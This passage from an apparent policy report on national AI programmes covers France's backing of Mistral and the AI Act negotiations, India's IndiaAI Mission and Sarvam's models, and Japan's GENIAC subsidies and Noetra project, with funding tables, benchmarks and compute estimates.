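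Mensch said in October that Mistral would catch the American leaders within a few months, according to Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026). The index gives little support for this. Artificial Analysis' *Análise de inteligência, desempenho e preço do Mistral Large 3* gives the previous flagship 9 points, so Mistral gained about 17 points in ten months. At that pace, it would need more than a year and a half to reach 59, even if Google's and Anthropic's scores did not improve. Limited computing power is probably one reason for the gap. Stock said that Mistral trained Large 4 on a 10-megawatt cluster, "a fraction of what all the competitors use."

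### Private money and public money

Most of Mistral's capital is private, and no French investor has led any of its main funding rounds.

| Date | Amount | Lead investor | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | €105 million | Lightspeed (US) | About €240 million |
| December 2023 | €385 million | Andreessen Horowitz (US) | About €2 billion |
| June 2024 | €600 million, partly debt | General Catalyst (US) | About €5.8 billion |
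| September 2025 | €1.7 billion | ASML (Netherlands) | €11.7 billion |
| September 2026 | €3 billion | Samsung Electronics (South Korea) | Over €21 billion |

ASML, which makes the machines used to print the most advanced chip circuits, invested €1.3 billion in Mistral for a stake of about 11 percent. It is a European industrial investor, not a government one.

The French state has been a minority shareholder in Mistral since its first funding round, through the public investment bank Bpifrance. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* lists Bpifrance again among the investors in the September 2026 round, along with the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg. One of the co-leads was the Scaleup Europe Fund, which the European Commission set up and the Swedish investment firm EQT manages. The announcement gives no individual amounts, but the round raised €3 billion at a valuation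 of more than €21 billion, which buys at most 14 percent of the company. Samsung and other private investors took part of that, so the public investors' new holdings must be quite small.

The state is also a Mistral customer. In January 2026 the armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement that gives the military and several defense research bodies access to Mistral's models. The newsletter longform.social also names the Caisse des Dépôts, a large public financial institution, and the government of Luxembourg as customers. It reports Mensch's estimate that France accounts for about 30 percent of sales. The French public sector's share is probably much smaller, since the 30 percent also includes private customers such as BNP Paribas, TotalEnergies and the shipping company CMA CGM.

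Public-sector demand is likely to grow. In June 2026, the month of the US order, Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced another €655 million for AI and a "sovereign" assistant for about a million state employees. Xinhua's *Le gouvernement français annonce 655 millions d'euros supplémentaires pour l'IA* (2026) quotes him as saying that France could not accept "new strategic dependencies" in digital technology. The state also barred officials from using tools such as ChatGPT, as Imperatrice (2026) reports in *ChatGPT interdit aux fonctionnaires*, and required them to use a French model instead, which few companies besides Mistral could supply. However, the €655 million is for computing, research and industry generally, and is not a grant to Mistral.

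Public spending accounts for even less of the largest figure in French AI policy, the €109 billion of investment in France that Macron announced at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, mainly for data centers. The UAE had pledged between €30 billion and €50 billion of this, more than any other state, including France. The Canadian investment company Brookfield had pledged €20 billion, and Bpifrance's share was €10 billion. Three months later MGX, the Abu Dhabi investment company, agreed with Bpifrance, Mistral and NVIDIA to build a 1.4-gigawatt computing campus near Paris.

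Mistral's own plans are smaller. In June 2025 it presented Mistral Compute, a European cloud service whose first phase called for 18,000 NVIDIA chips, nearly five times as many as it used for Large 4. It has been building data centers south of Paris and in Sweden, and intends to rent out part of the capacity. These projects depend on American hardware. Lacroix told Gerut (2026), in *‘Getting control where we can’*, that Europe has "no equivalent" to these chips.

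Mistral's revenue is growing fast from a low base. Nolan puts its annualized revenue at more than $400 million in 2025 and reports that the company was on track to pass $1 billion by the end of 2026. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $47 billion in mid-2026. Most of Mistral's revenue comes from Europe, but estimates of the share from elsewhere differ. Nolan puts it at about 40 percent, while Mensch's figures in longform.social imply 25 percent.

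### The fight over the AI Act

France's most important help for Mistral may have been diplomatic. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, began in April 2021 as a proposal to regulate AI according to its use. Software for screening job applicants, for example, would face strict duties, while a general-purpose model with no fixed use would face almost none. After ChatGPT's release, the European Parliament sought to close this gap, and in June 2023 it voted for binding duties on developers of "foundation models," its term for general-purpose models. Developers would have to assess risks and disclose copyrighted training material, among other duties.

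Parliament then had to agree on a final text with the member governments. By late October, negotiators were converging on two tiers, with light duties for all such models and heavier ones for the most powerful. In November, France, Germany and Italy objected. Parliament's representatives walked out of a meeting on November 10, and for some weeks the whole law seemed at risk of failing.

The three governments set out their alternative in a joint paper later that month. The law would regulate applications and leave the underlying models to "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct." Developers would have to publish model cards, short documents describing a model's capabilities, limits and test results. There would be no penalties at first, but the EU could introduce them if developers repeatedly broke the code. France and Germany each had a domestic developer to protect, Mistral in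 France and the Heidelberg start-up Aleph Alpha in Germany.

The French made two main arguments. The first was that a model's danger depends on its use. The same model can summarize a novel or help reject a loan application, so the law should apply to whoever puts it to a risky use. Mensch argued that regulating uses would still improve the models, because businesses with legal duties would demand safe ones from their suppliers. The second argument was that compliance costs weigh more on a company with a few dozen employees than on Google, and Europe had only just produced a contender. Macron made this point in December, warning that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer invented.

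Critics answered that some flaws originate in the model, where the businesses using it cannot see or fix them. If the law covered only applications, thousands of small European firms would carry the legal risk for defects in a handful of mostly American models. Some small-business associations supported rules for large models for this reason. Critics also doubted that companies would follow a code that carried no penalties when doing so cost them money.

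They were suspicious of the lobbying, too. Cédric O, who was Macron's minister for digital affairs until 2022, became a co-founding adviser to Mistral, held shares in it and handled much of its public affairs. In office he had favored stricter regulation of technology companies, but he now campaigned against the tougher provisions for models. Thierry Breton, the French commissioner responsible for the law, said Mistral was defending its business, not the general interest. France's transparency authority eventually found no fault with O's move to the private sector, according to Nolan.

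The critics were right that responsibility can't rest entirely with the users of a model. Their position also conflicted less with French interests than the French government admitted, because in 2023 the stricter tier of rules would have applied mainly to OpenAI and Google. The French had a stronger argument when they doubted that lawmakers could draw a lasting line between powerful models and the rest.

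Negotiators reached a deal on December 8 after three days of talks. The final law has binding duties in two tiers:

- All developers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to businesses that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.
- Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for serious dangers, reduce them, report major incidents and protect the model against theft. The law presumes that a model belongs in this tier if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

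France failed to block binding rules but won some concessions. Developers can use a code of practice to show they comply, and most open-source models below the higher tier are exempt from the documentation duties. The threshold for that tier was also high enough to exclude the models Mistral had released by then. France kept pressing for changes into the new year, and all 27 governments approved the text on February 2, 2024.

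Large 4 shows how quickly the threshold has aged. With 49 billion parameters in use for each token, the rule of thumb gives

10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 49 billion) ≈ 34 trillion tokens

before the later stages of training. Mistral has not published the number of tokens, but its 3,800 chips could perform 10²⁵ operations in about a month at 40 percent of their maximum speed. A line that was supposed to single out the world's largest developers in 2023 is now within reach of a company that describes its own computing power as a fraction of theirs. Mensch still lobbies for looser thresholds.

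The Microsoft deal came 24 days after the governments' vote. Microsoft agreed to offer Mistral Large, the company's first closed flagship, to its cloud customers and to invest €15 million that would convert into shares. Members of the European Parliament were furious because they had heard for months that strict rules would cripple an independent European champion, and now Mistral had partnered with one of the largest American technology companies and stopped publishing the weights of its best model. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green who had worked on the law, complained that Mistral had "played" European regulators.

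Microsoft's investment was less than 1 percent of Mistral's valuation at the time, and the British competition authority decided it did not justify a merger investigation. Access to Microsoft's customers was worth much more. The deal weakened the claim that helping Mistral would reduce Europe's dependence on American companies, and Mistral has since expanded the partnership. But the deal doesn't prove that Mistral's arguments about the law were insincere, since a small company with high costs has good reason to want both lighter rules and a large distributor.

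### A start-up that the state adopted

Three researchers, not the French government, started Mistral, with mostly private money, when ChatGPT had made investors eager to fund such companies. That fits the demonstration route, except that investors, rather than officials, needed persuading. The fear of dependence was present from the start but became much more prominent later. In May 2026 Mensch told the National Assembly that Europe had about two years to build its own AI infrastructure or become a "vassal state," and he described the US order a month later as "a validation" of his warnings. In October he warned that Europe would get only "leftovers" if it gave up on frontier AI, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*. He may believe this, but he also uses the argument to sell Mistral.

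The French state began supporting Mistral early. In September 2023, about a week before the company released its first model, the government appointed a commission on generative AI whose members included Mensch and Cédric O. Two months later, French diplomats were arguing for Mistral's position in Brussels. In February 2025, Macron urged television viewers to download Mistral's chatbot instead of ChatGPT.

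Under the criteria CNAS uses for its index, Bpifrance's investment is a reasonable basis for counting Mistral as a sovereign AI project, though the military contract alone might look like an ordinary purchase. French ministers still can't direct Mistral to train a particular model, as the Emirati government could with MBZUAI, its own university in Abu Dhabi. They can block a foreign takeover, because France's foreign investment rules cover AI. BLOOM was closer to a public program, since the state owned the computer and paid for the training.

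Mensch is uneasy with Mistral's role as national champion. He told Nolan that sovereignty "is not about being isolated" but about having some influence in the value chain, and he presents Mistral as a global company. The French and European public stake in Mistral has become more visible since June 2026, but the company still depends on private investors for most of the money it needs for more chips. If they stopped investing, France would have to decide whether to pay for frontier-scale training itself, which it has never done.

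## The IndiaAI Mission and the models it paid for

Unlike the French state, which adopted an existing start-up, the Indian government first decided that the country should have its own models, then chose companies to build them and subsidized their computing.

India's effort began with translation. The constitution lists 22 "scheduled" languages for official support, and most Indians don't speak English. In July 2022, four months before ChatGPT's release, Prime Minister Narendra Modi launched Bhashini, a public platform that Singh and Sengupta describe as a way to make digital services available in these languages. Developers and government departments can use its speech recognition and translation software through an API. Much of the software came from AI4Bharat, a research group at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras. Vivek Raghavan and Pratyush Kumar, who had worked with the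 group, founded Sarvam AI in Bengaluru in 2023.

### From Altman's remark to DeepSeek R1

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, visited Delhi in June 2023. Rajan Anandan, a venture capitalist who used to run Google's business in India, asked him where an Indian team should start if it wanted to build foundation models. Altman replied, "it's totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models," but said it was their job to try anyway. The chief executive of the Indian IT company Tech Mahindra posted the answer on Twitter with the words "CHALLENGE ACCEPTED."

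NDTV's *Challenge accepted Tech Mahindra CEO takes up ChatGPT founder's dare* reports that Altman then objected that this was out of context, because the question had been about competing with $10 million. When he returned in February 2025, he told the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, that staying at the frontier was still expensive, according to Storyboard18's *Sam Altman clarifies AI cost remarks, says low-cost LLMs are now doable*.

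The cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission on March 7, 2024, with a budget of ₹10,372 crore, or about $1.25 billion. A minister told the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house of parliament, that the money would be spent over five years. The whole budget is less than half of what Mistral raised in September 2026. PMIndia's *Cabinet approves ambitious IndiaAI mission to strengthen the AI innovation ecosystem* lists seven parts, including at least 10,000 GPUs, a data platform, finance for start-ups and the development of Indian models. It also lists "tech sovereignty" among the aims.

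The formal call for Indian foundation models came on January 30, 2025, ten days after DeepSeek released R1. Most of the preparation predated R1, though the timing made the call look like a reaction. According to the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) press release *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025), the ministry had invited companies in August 2024 to supply GPUs. Vaishnaw also said that officials had been working with experts on a framework for an Indian model for 18 months. That puts the start around July 2023, soon after Altman's remark, though ChatGPT's success is a more likely reason for it.

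R1 probably affected the timing of the call and certainly gave the minister a better argument. *India's foundation artificial intelligence model in 8-10 months* (Aryan, 2025) reports that Vaishnaw told journalists DeepSeek had needed 2,000 GPUs and GPT-4 25,000, while India would have nearly 15,000 high-end ones. If a Chinese company could manage with so few, lack of money was a weaker excuse for not building a model. He expected at least six developers to produce models within ten months. The first launches took more than twelve months and came from three developers. Vaishnaw also planned to host DeepSeek's model on Indian servers, so R1 was useful to India as software as well as an example.

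### Cheap computing in return for shares

Private companies, not the government, buy most of the chips and rent them out at prices set by auction, and the mission pays part of the bill. For each type of chip, the lowest bidder sets the price, and other companies can join only if they match it. The first ten suppliers included Jio Platforms, Tata Communications, Yotta and E2E Networks. The table below shows some of the winning hourly prices from January 2025, and its last column shows what a user pays if the mission covers 40 percent.

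| Chip | List price (₹) | Winning bid (₹) | After subsidy (₹) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H200 SXM | 645 | 140 | 84 |
| NVIDIA H100 SXM | 480 | 170 | 102 |
| NVIDIA A100 80GB | 226 | 151 | 91 |
| AMD MI300X | 378 | 210 | 126 |
| Intel Gaudi 2 | 110 | 64 | 38 |

Discounts from list price overstate the savings, because the H100's list price of about $5.50 an hour was roughly twice the global rate of $2.50 to $3 that Aryan gives. The winning bid of about $2 was between a fifth and a third below the global rate. The subsidy then brought the price down to about $1.20, less than half the global rate.

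The pool grew from 18,693 GPUs to more than 34,000 by the end of May 2025, according to the government press release *India’s Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (PIB, 2025). How much of this capacity Indians use is less clear. ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the mission had approved 9.3 million GPU hours for 237 projects, which the whole pool could supply in less than two weeks. In October, Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reported that suppliers would probably offer capacity to foreign companies too, which suggests that Indian customers don't use all of it, at least at the prices suppliers want.

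The 9.3 million hours can't include all the GPU time the mission promised its model developers, because Sarvam alone was to have 4,096 H100s for six months, or almost 18 million GPU-hours. Outlook Business' *Sarvam AI to Open‑Source IndiaAI Mission’s Foundational LLMs* puts Sarvam's subsidy at ₹98.68 crore, the mission's largest at the time.

The terms for these developers are confusing. The call for proposals offered grants or computing credits, released as a project reached its milestones, with the possibility of state investment later. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups Building Foundational AI* reports that the government covers the full computing cost of training a foundation model, and 40 percent for other uses. But other reports give 40 percent for Sarvam as well. The figures suggest a way to reconcile them:

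₹98.68 crore ÷ 17.9 million hours ≈ ₹55 per hour

That is 40 percent of ₹138, close to the winning bid of ₹139 for a six-month H100 rental. So the ₹98.68 crore was probably an outright grant for 40 percent of the bill, leaving about ₹148 crore. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam Under IndiaAI Mission Support* reports that Sarvam gave the government debentures, a form of debt that must convert into shares, in return for computing support. The government was expected to get 1 to 2 percent of the company, which was valued at about $1.5 billion. ₹148 crore is a little over 1 percent of that valuation, so the debentures may well have covered the rest of the bill.

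On this reading, Sarvam paid no cash for its computing and gave the government a very small stake instead. *AI Firms Getting GPU Sops May See Govt at the Table* (Das, 2025) reported that the ministry was considering a larger stake, of 2 to 4 percent. Private investors own far more of Sarvam than the state does. HCLTech, an Indian IT company, led the first part of Sarvam's 2026 funding round, which raised $234 million.

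The mission also runs AIKosha, a website where researchers and start-ups can find datasets and models. It opened in March 2025 with about 300 datasets, many of them for translation between Indian languages. The platform is for non-personal data, which limits privacy risks but also excludes much of what people write and say. Developers can also distribute their own work there, and Sarvam has posted its model weights.

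### Choosing the developers

The ministry said it would judge proposals on their team, technical plan, timetable, budget and likely uses, and it required developers to train on Indian data. It received 67 proposals at first and later more than 500. On April 26, 2025, it chose Sarvam to train a model from scratch. It added three more start-ups, Soket, Gnani.ai and Gan AI, in May and eight more developers in September, as IMPRI's *From Proposals to Products* records. The September group included Tech Mahindra, which had accepted Altman's challenge, and BharatGen, a government-backed consortium led by IIT Bombay.

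Sarvam soon drew public criticism. In May 2025, a month after its selection, it released Sarvam-M, a 24-billion-parameter model fine-tuned from Mistral Small. Deedy Das, an investor at the American firm Menlo Ventures, called the release "embarrassing" because only 23 people had downloaded the model in two days, while a model by two Korean students was getting around 200,000 downloads a month. Others asked why the company chosen to build India's sovereign model was adapting a French one.

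Sarvam replied that the model was a stepping stone, and that it scored about 20 percent better on average than the Mistral original on Indian-language tests. Two days was too short for the download count to mean much. The complaint about the base model was fairer, but critics had confused two projects. The government had chosen Sarvam to build a different model from scratch, and Sarvam had only just begun that work. Sarvam later agreed to publish the weights of its government-backed models after technology figures publicly pressed for this.

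### The models shown in Delhi

Sarvam presented its new models, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, at the AI summit in Delhi in February 2026. It trained both in India on the mission's chips. Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* describes them as mixture-of-experts models with 128 experts. The smaller model uses 2.4 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 16 trillion tokens, while the larger uses about 10 billion and was trained on 12 trillion. Both are licensed under Apache 2.0.

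Much of the training data is in India's ten most widely spoken languages, and the models also accept Indian languages written in Latin letters, as people often type them on their phones. Sarvam designed its tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, for all 22 scheduled languages. A tokenizer made for English may break one Odia or Santali word into many tokens. Since users pay by the token and the model produces one token at a time, the same answer costs more and takes longer. Sarvam's tokenizer splits Indian words into fewer tokens than those of the other open models the company tested, which is a practical benefit even where a foreign model answers factual questions better.

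Sarvam compared the larger model with three open-weight models from the summer of 2025:

| Test | Sarvam 105B | GLM-4.5-Air | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3-Next 80B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 81.7 | 81.4 | 80.8 | 82.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 78.7 | 75.0 | 80.1 | 77.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (coding problems) | 71.7 | 59.5 | 72.3 | 68.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 45.0 | 57.6 | 50.6 | 34.5 |
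| Tau2 (multi-step tasks with tools) | 68.3 | 53.2 | 65.8 | 55.0 |

Sarvam's model did well for a first large model. It roughly matched American and Chinese models of similar size that were about six months old, though it was clearly worse than two of them at repairing software.

The 105B model's lead in Indian languages is larger but harder to interpret. Sarvam wrote 110 prompts in English, translated them into 22 languages in both native and Latin script, and had Google's Gemini 3 compare the answers in pairs. The model won 90 percent of the comparisons on average, and 84 percent in science, mathematics and coding. However, translated English prompts are not what a farmer in Odisha would ask, and the scoring covered fluency, script and length as well as usefulness. The result is good evidence that the model writes Indian languages better than its rivals, but weaker evidence that its answers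 are more often correct.

Sarvam built its own models, partly with foreign technology. NVIDIA's *Sarvam Brings Sovereign AI to 1.4 Billion People* lists NVIDIA chips, networking, software and Nemotron datasets among what Sarvam used. Sarvam based its reinforcement learning on GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1, and its larger model has a memory-saving design that DeepSeek had also introduced. R1 therefore helped enable the Indian program, even though Sarvam used none of R1's weights.

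The 105B model took about 0.7 × 10²⁴ operations to train by the rule of thumb for training compute, a fifth of what Falcon-180B took in 2023. Sarvam's 4,096 chips, running at 40 percent of their maximum speed, could have pre-trained both models in about a week. Real training is less efficient, and a company making its first large model also needs plenty of computing for experiments and failed runs. But if Sarvam had the chips for anything like six months, GPU supply was probably not the reason its models were small.

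BharatGen showed Param2, a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion parameters that covers all 22 scheduled languages, at the same summit. Its predecessor, Param-1, had 2.9 billion parameters and worked in English and Hindi. Gnani.ai presented a model that responds to speech with speech. That ability may matter more than test scores in India, where many people would rather talk to a phone than type.

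### Frontier models or small ones

Before the mission chose its first developer, Indians were already arguing about whether to build large models at all. Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of the IT company Infosys who led the creation of India's digital identity system, said in 2024 that India should leave the expensive models to Silicon Valley. He said India could use those models to generate training data for its own small models and focus on applications. In January 2026, the finance ministry's *Economic Survey* also favored small models for particular tasks over a race for scale, and Vaishnaw himself said that models of 20 to 50 billion parameters could handle about 95 percent of uses.

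Aravind Srinivas, the Indian-born chief executive of the American AI company Perplexity, disagreed with Nilekani in January 2025. He argued that Indians had to learn to train their own models as well as build on other people's. Engineers who have only adapted foreign models can't easily train one from scratch if they lose access to them.

Nilekani's side has the better argument on cost. The mission's whole budget would not pay for a lasting place at the frontier, and a crop adviser or a benefits helpline doesn't need a model that can do research-level physics. But his plan assumes that foreign companies will keep letting Indians train on their models' output. Anthropic now screens for this kind of training when the aim is to build a competitor. Open-weight models avoid the problem for as long as their developers keep releasing them.

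The government approved 20 models, 12 large and 8 small. By November 2026, the start-up Soket had released a model called EKA-1, and another start-up, ZenteiQ, had released two models, with 2 billion and 5 billion parameters. IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026) reports a further launch on November 26. Several of the chosen developers, including Tech Mahindra, were still due to deliver models over the next 12 to 15 months.

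Sarvam is also pursuing both larger models and cheaper ones. Kanchwala, in *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model*, reports that in July 2026 the company announced plans to train a model with more than a trillion parameters from scratch. In November it released an improved 105B model that can run on a single 96-gigabyte graphics card. 葉 (2026), in *印度 Sarvam AI 發表升級版開源模型 單張顯卡即可運行*, reports that the model's score on Sarvam's Indian-language test rose from 30.1 to 79.1, and that its price fell from $0.44 to $0.15 per million tokens. Sarvam compares the model with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's cheapest. Being able to run a model on a single card may matter more than its size to a bank or state government that wants to keep its data in its own building.

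The company has also begun to sell access to other developers' models, including Chinese ones, through a service called Token Factory. Critics said it was abandoning its original purpose. Kumar answered that running models for customers doesn't conflict with training its own, and promised more releases within two weeks. In *Sarvam AI Offers Chinese Models*, the columnist Bordoloi (2026) took a hopeful view of India's position. Hosting an open Chinese model in India keeps the data in the country but does not help India develop the ability to build such models itself.

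The government may soon create a larger market for Indian models. Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models in critical* (2026) reports that officials are considering telling critical departments, in sectors including defense and aerospace, to avoid foreign frontier models completely. One official said that some Indian models had reached up to 80 percent of the capacity of the leading models.

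How close Sarvam 105B comes to frontier models depends heavily on the test. The February version scored 90.6 on MMLU, an old test on which no model can now do much better. On Humanity's Last Exam it scored 11.2, about a quarter of the score of Claude Sonnet 5, which is not Anthropic's best model. Singh and Sengupta warned in 2025 that India also had no coordinated way to update, correct and monitor models after release. An Indian model in a defense ministry would be safe from a foreign cutoff, but someone would still have to maintain it, and the ministry would be giving up much stronger tools for the hardest work, such as finding flaws in software.

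## Japan's subsidies for company-built models

Japan's government first subsidized dozens of smaller projects that companies and laboratories had designed themselves. It did not pick one group to build a large national model until June 2026, whereas India's government asked for national models from the start.

Sam Altman met Prime Minister Fumio Kishida in Tokyo in April 2023 and said OpenAI was considering opening an office in Japan. The government's chief spokesman said ministries might use ChatGPT if they could resolve their concerns about privacy and security. OpenAI opened the office in April 2024, its first in Asia, and offered Japanese customers a version of GPT-4 tuned for their language.

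By then the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) was also paying for domestic AI. In June 2023 it agreed to cover about half the cost of a GPU cloud from Sakura Internet, a Japanese hosting company. In that year's supplementary budget, METI then listed ¥156.6 billion for computing and ¥29 billion for developers, about $1.2 billion in all. Japan welcomed OpenAI in the same year that it started funding alternatives to it.

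### Public machines and subsidized clouds

Japan already had two public supercomputers that could train language models. One is ABCI, a machine built for AI that the national research institute AIST has run since 2018. METI described it as the country's largest AI computer, at 0.8 exaflops (0.8 × 10¹⁸ operations per second), and set aside ¥40 billion of the 2023 money to raise that to 4.25 exaflops. The new version opened in January 2025 with 6,128 NVIDIA H200 chips. According to ABCI's *Large Generative AI Development Support Program*, AIST invited teams building language models to compete for large blocks of time on the machine in fiscal 2023, then opened the scheme to other kinds of generative AI.

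Fugaku, at the research institute RIKEN in Kobe, was the world's fastest supercomputer from 2020 to 2022. It runs on general-purpose processors from Fujitsu instead of GPUs. A group of universities and companies used about an eleventh of the machine to train Fugaku-LLM, a 13-billion-parameter model that they released in May 2024. The project showed that a team could train a language model without NVIDIA's chips, but the model was small, and the main Japanese developers have continued to use GPUs.

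Most of the new computing money went to companies. In April 2024 METI offered up to ¥72.5 billion to five cloud projects, including ¥50.1 billion for Sakura and ¥10.2 billion for the telecommunications company KDDI. Economy Middle East reports that the companies must in return give developers of generative AI access to the machines for at least three years. SoftBank received similar support a month later. Asia Business Daily's *One-Third Support for AI Supercomputer Development Costs* puts the subsidies to the first five companies at between a third and a half of their costs, so the companies still carried much of the risk.

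### GENIAC

The Generative AI Accelerator Challenge, or GENIAC, helps the developers themselves. METI runs it with NEDO, a government agency that funds industrial research. Developers apply with a project, and the winners get a subsidy toward the computing they use over the following months. METI's *Selection of 16 New Projects to support the development of AI Models* (2026) gives the timetable of the four cycles so far:

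| Cycle | Development period | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | February to August 2024 | 10 |
| 2 | October 2024 to April 2025 | 19 |
| 3 | August 2025 to March 2026 | 24 |
| 4 | Fiscal 2026 (to March 2027) | 16 |

The first group included the National Institute of Informatics (NII), the University of Tokyo, Fujitsu, a subsidiary of the Tokyo AI company Preferred Networks, and Sakana AI, a start-up co-founded by two former Google researchers. Participants could adapt existing models rather than train from scratch, as ABEJA did when it adapted Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B to Japanese. They have to share some of what they learn, and METI had all 19 companies in the second cycle present their results at a public event. Large cloud companies that had supplied computing also took part, so some of the money for Japanese models probably went to American cloud providers.

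GENIAC spreads a modest budget over many projects, often for a single industry such as medicine or law. This approach suits a government that doesn't know which uses will succeed, but it can't produce a frontier model because no participant gets enough computing power for long enough.

### LLM-jp, PLaMo and Sarashina

Three developers have trained sizable general-purpose models from scratch. LLM-jp, an open research community led by NII, started in 2023 and publishes its models, training data and tools. Preferred Networks, which also designs AI chips, develops the PLaMo models. SB Intuitions, a subsidiary of the telecommunications company SoftBank Corp., develops the Sarashina models. The last column below gives estimates of training compute based on the earlier rule of thumb.

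| Model | Year | Parameters (billions) | Tokens (trillions) | Compute (10²⁴ operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fugaku-LLM | 2024 | 13 | 0.4 | 0.03 |
| Sarashina2-70B | 2024 | 70 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| PLaMo-100B | 2024 | 100 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| LLM-jp-3 172B | 2024 | 172 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| LLM-jp-4 8B | 2026 | 8.6 | 12 | 0.6 |
| LLM-jp-4 32B-A3B | 2026 | 32 (about 3 per token) | 12 | 0.2 |

None of these models took as much computing to train as Falcon-180B did in 2023. LLM-jp's newest models took less than its largest 2024 model because NII made them much smaller, even though it trained them on nearly six times as much text.

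The change seems to have worked. NII reported in 2024 that LLM-jp-3 172B outperformed GPT-3.5 in Japanese. NII's *Release of New Japanese LLMs* reports that the new models beat GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on several standard benchmarks. That is impressive for models of this size, but GPT-4o was almost two years old when NII released them in April 2026. JST's *NII develops new domestic LL trained on a high-quality corpus* (2026) compares models using llm-jp-eval, a test suite that LLM-jp itself maintains.

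LLM-jp is also a small operation. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) credits 17 people with the main roles, and one of them, Takashi Kodama, appears under every heading except advice and management.

Preferred Networks trained PLaMo-100B in GENIAC's first cycle and reported results competitive with GPT-4 specifically on Japanese tasks. The company's current commercial model, PLaMo 3.0 Prime, came out in June 2026 and, according to Asia Times, sells for less than half the price of comparable models from OpenAI and others. Price may be a better selling point than performance for customers that mostly need to process Japanese documents.

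SB Intuitions built Sarashina2-8x70B from Sarashina2-70B by "upcycling," which means copying parts of a trained model to make several experts and then training the result further. LLM-jp lists the larger model at 465 billion parameters, less than eight times 70 billion because the experts share the rest of the network. The model's license prohibits commercial use. NICT (2026), a national research institute that works with SB Intuitions on safety, says the company aims for the best Japanese-language performance among domestic models. SoftBank has sold Sarashina through its own sovereign cloud since the end of June 2026 (クラウド Watch, *ソフトバンク、ソブリンクラウドサービス「Cloud PF Type A」で国産生成AI「Sarashina」を提供*, 2026).

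The government has started testing models from five Japanese companies on its internal AI service, according to the Digital Agency's *Government AI GENAI starts trial use of Domestic Foundation Models*.

### The trillion-yen plan

In slides, METI (2025) said that it had so far sought an advantage in industrial data and specific uses, but would now also build up the ability to develop general-purpose models, for the sake of security and innovation.

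In December, Jiji Press' *Japan Eyes 1-T.-Yen Aid for Domestic AI Development* (2025) reported that the government planned about ¥1 trillion ($6.2 billion) of aid over five years, and expected a new company with investment from SoftBank and more than ten others to apply for it. Some headlines put the project at ¥3 trillion, which included ¥2 trillion that SoftBank intended to spend on data centers, according to The Daily Star's *Japan plans $19 billion domestic AI project*.

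The new company, now called Noetra, appeared in April 2026 with SoftBank, Sony, NEC and Honda as its core members. On June 30 NEDO selected it to develop the model, with AIST doing longer-term research alongside. The press had identified the likely winner six months earlier, so the competition was probably not very open.

Honda's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model* reports 44 investors. The main participants include the robot makers Fanuc and Yaskawa, the three largest banks, Hitachi, Fujitsu, Preferred Networks and Sakana AI. Toyota and the telecommunications company NTT are not on the published list. Several of these companies sell competing AI products, and the manufacturers compete with one another, so getting them to pool factory data may be harder than raising money from them.

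Noetra's model is mainly for "physical AI," meaning AI that controls robots and other machinery. The company plans three stages:

- a reasoning model with strong Japanese, in phases from fiscal 2026, which ends in March 2027;
- a model that also handles images, video and audio, by fiscal 2028;
- a model that understands space and physical properties well enough for use in the real world, by fiscal 2030.

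NEDO's *公募説明会* (2026), a set of briefing slides from February, sets a modest first goal of matching the basic performance of the open models that Japanese companies already use. NEDO also plans to release the trained weights within Japan, whereas MBZUAI lets anyone in the world download K2 Horizon.

The government has budgeted ¥387.3 billion (about $2.4 billion) for fiscal 2026, nearly twice the five-year budget of the IndiaAI Mission. The rest of the funding is less certain, because NEDO's March 2026 basic plan, *「AI ロボット・フィジカル AI を見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」基本計画*, provides for outside experts to test the model every year, after which the agency can change the project's goals or end it.

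Noetra began full-scale research in July 2026 with funding, partners, engineers on loan and rented computing power in Japan. It plans to build its own computing center with about 27,500 of NVIDIA's new Rubin chips. Construction will begin in April 2027, and the center should open in June 2028, nine months before the March 2029 deadline for the second stage.

### What CNAS counts

This plan probably explains much of Japan's place in the CNAS ranking, in which Japan and the UAE together account for nearly two-thirds of disclosed sovereign AI investment. CNAS adds up announced roadmaps, signals of intent, signed contracts, approved budgets and money already spent, because its source documents don't consistently separate them. It therefore warns against reading the totals as money spent.

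Noetra shows how much announced funding can differ from money spent. Its announced figure is ¥1 trillion and its first-year budget is ¥387.3 billion, but almost none of that money can have reached suppliers and engineers by the end of June, when CNAS last updated its data. The cloud subsidies are similar on a smaller scale, since ¥72.5 billion was a maximum. The ranking is therefore a fair guide to which governments have promised most, but gives little indication of how many chips they have running. It also makes a country that publishes one large multi-year figure look more committed than one that approves the same amount year by year.

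### Officials' reasons

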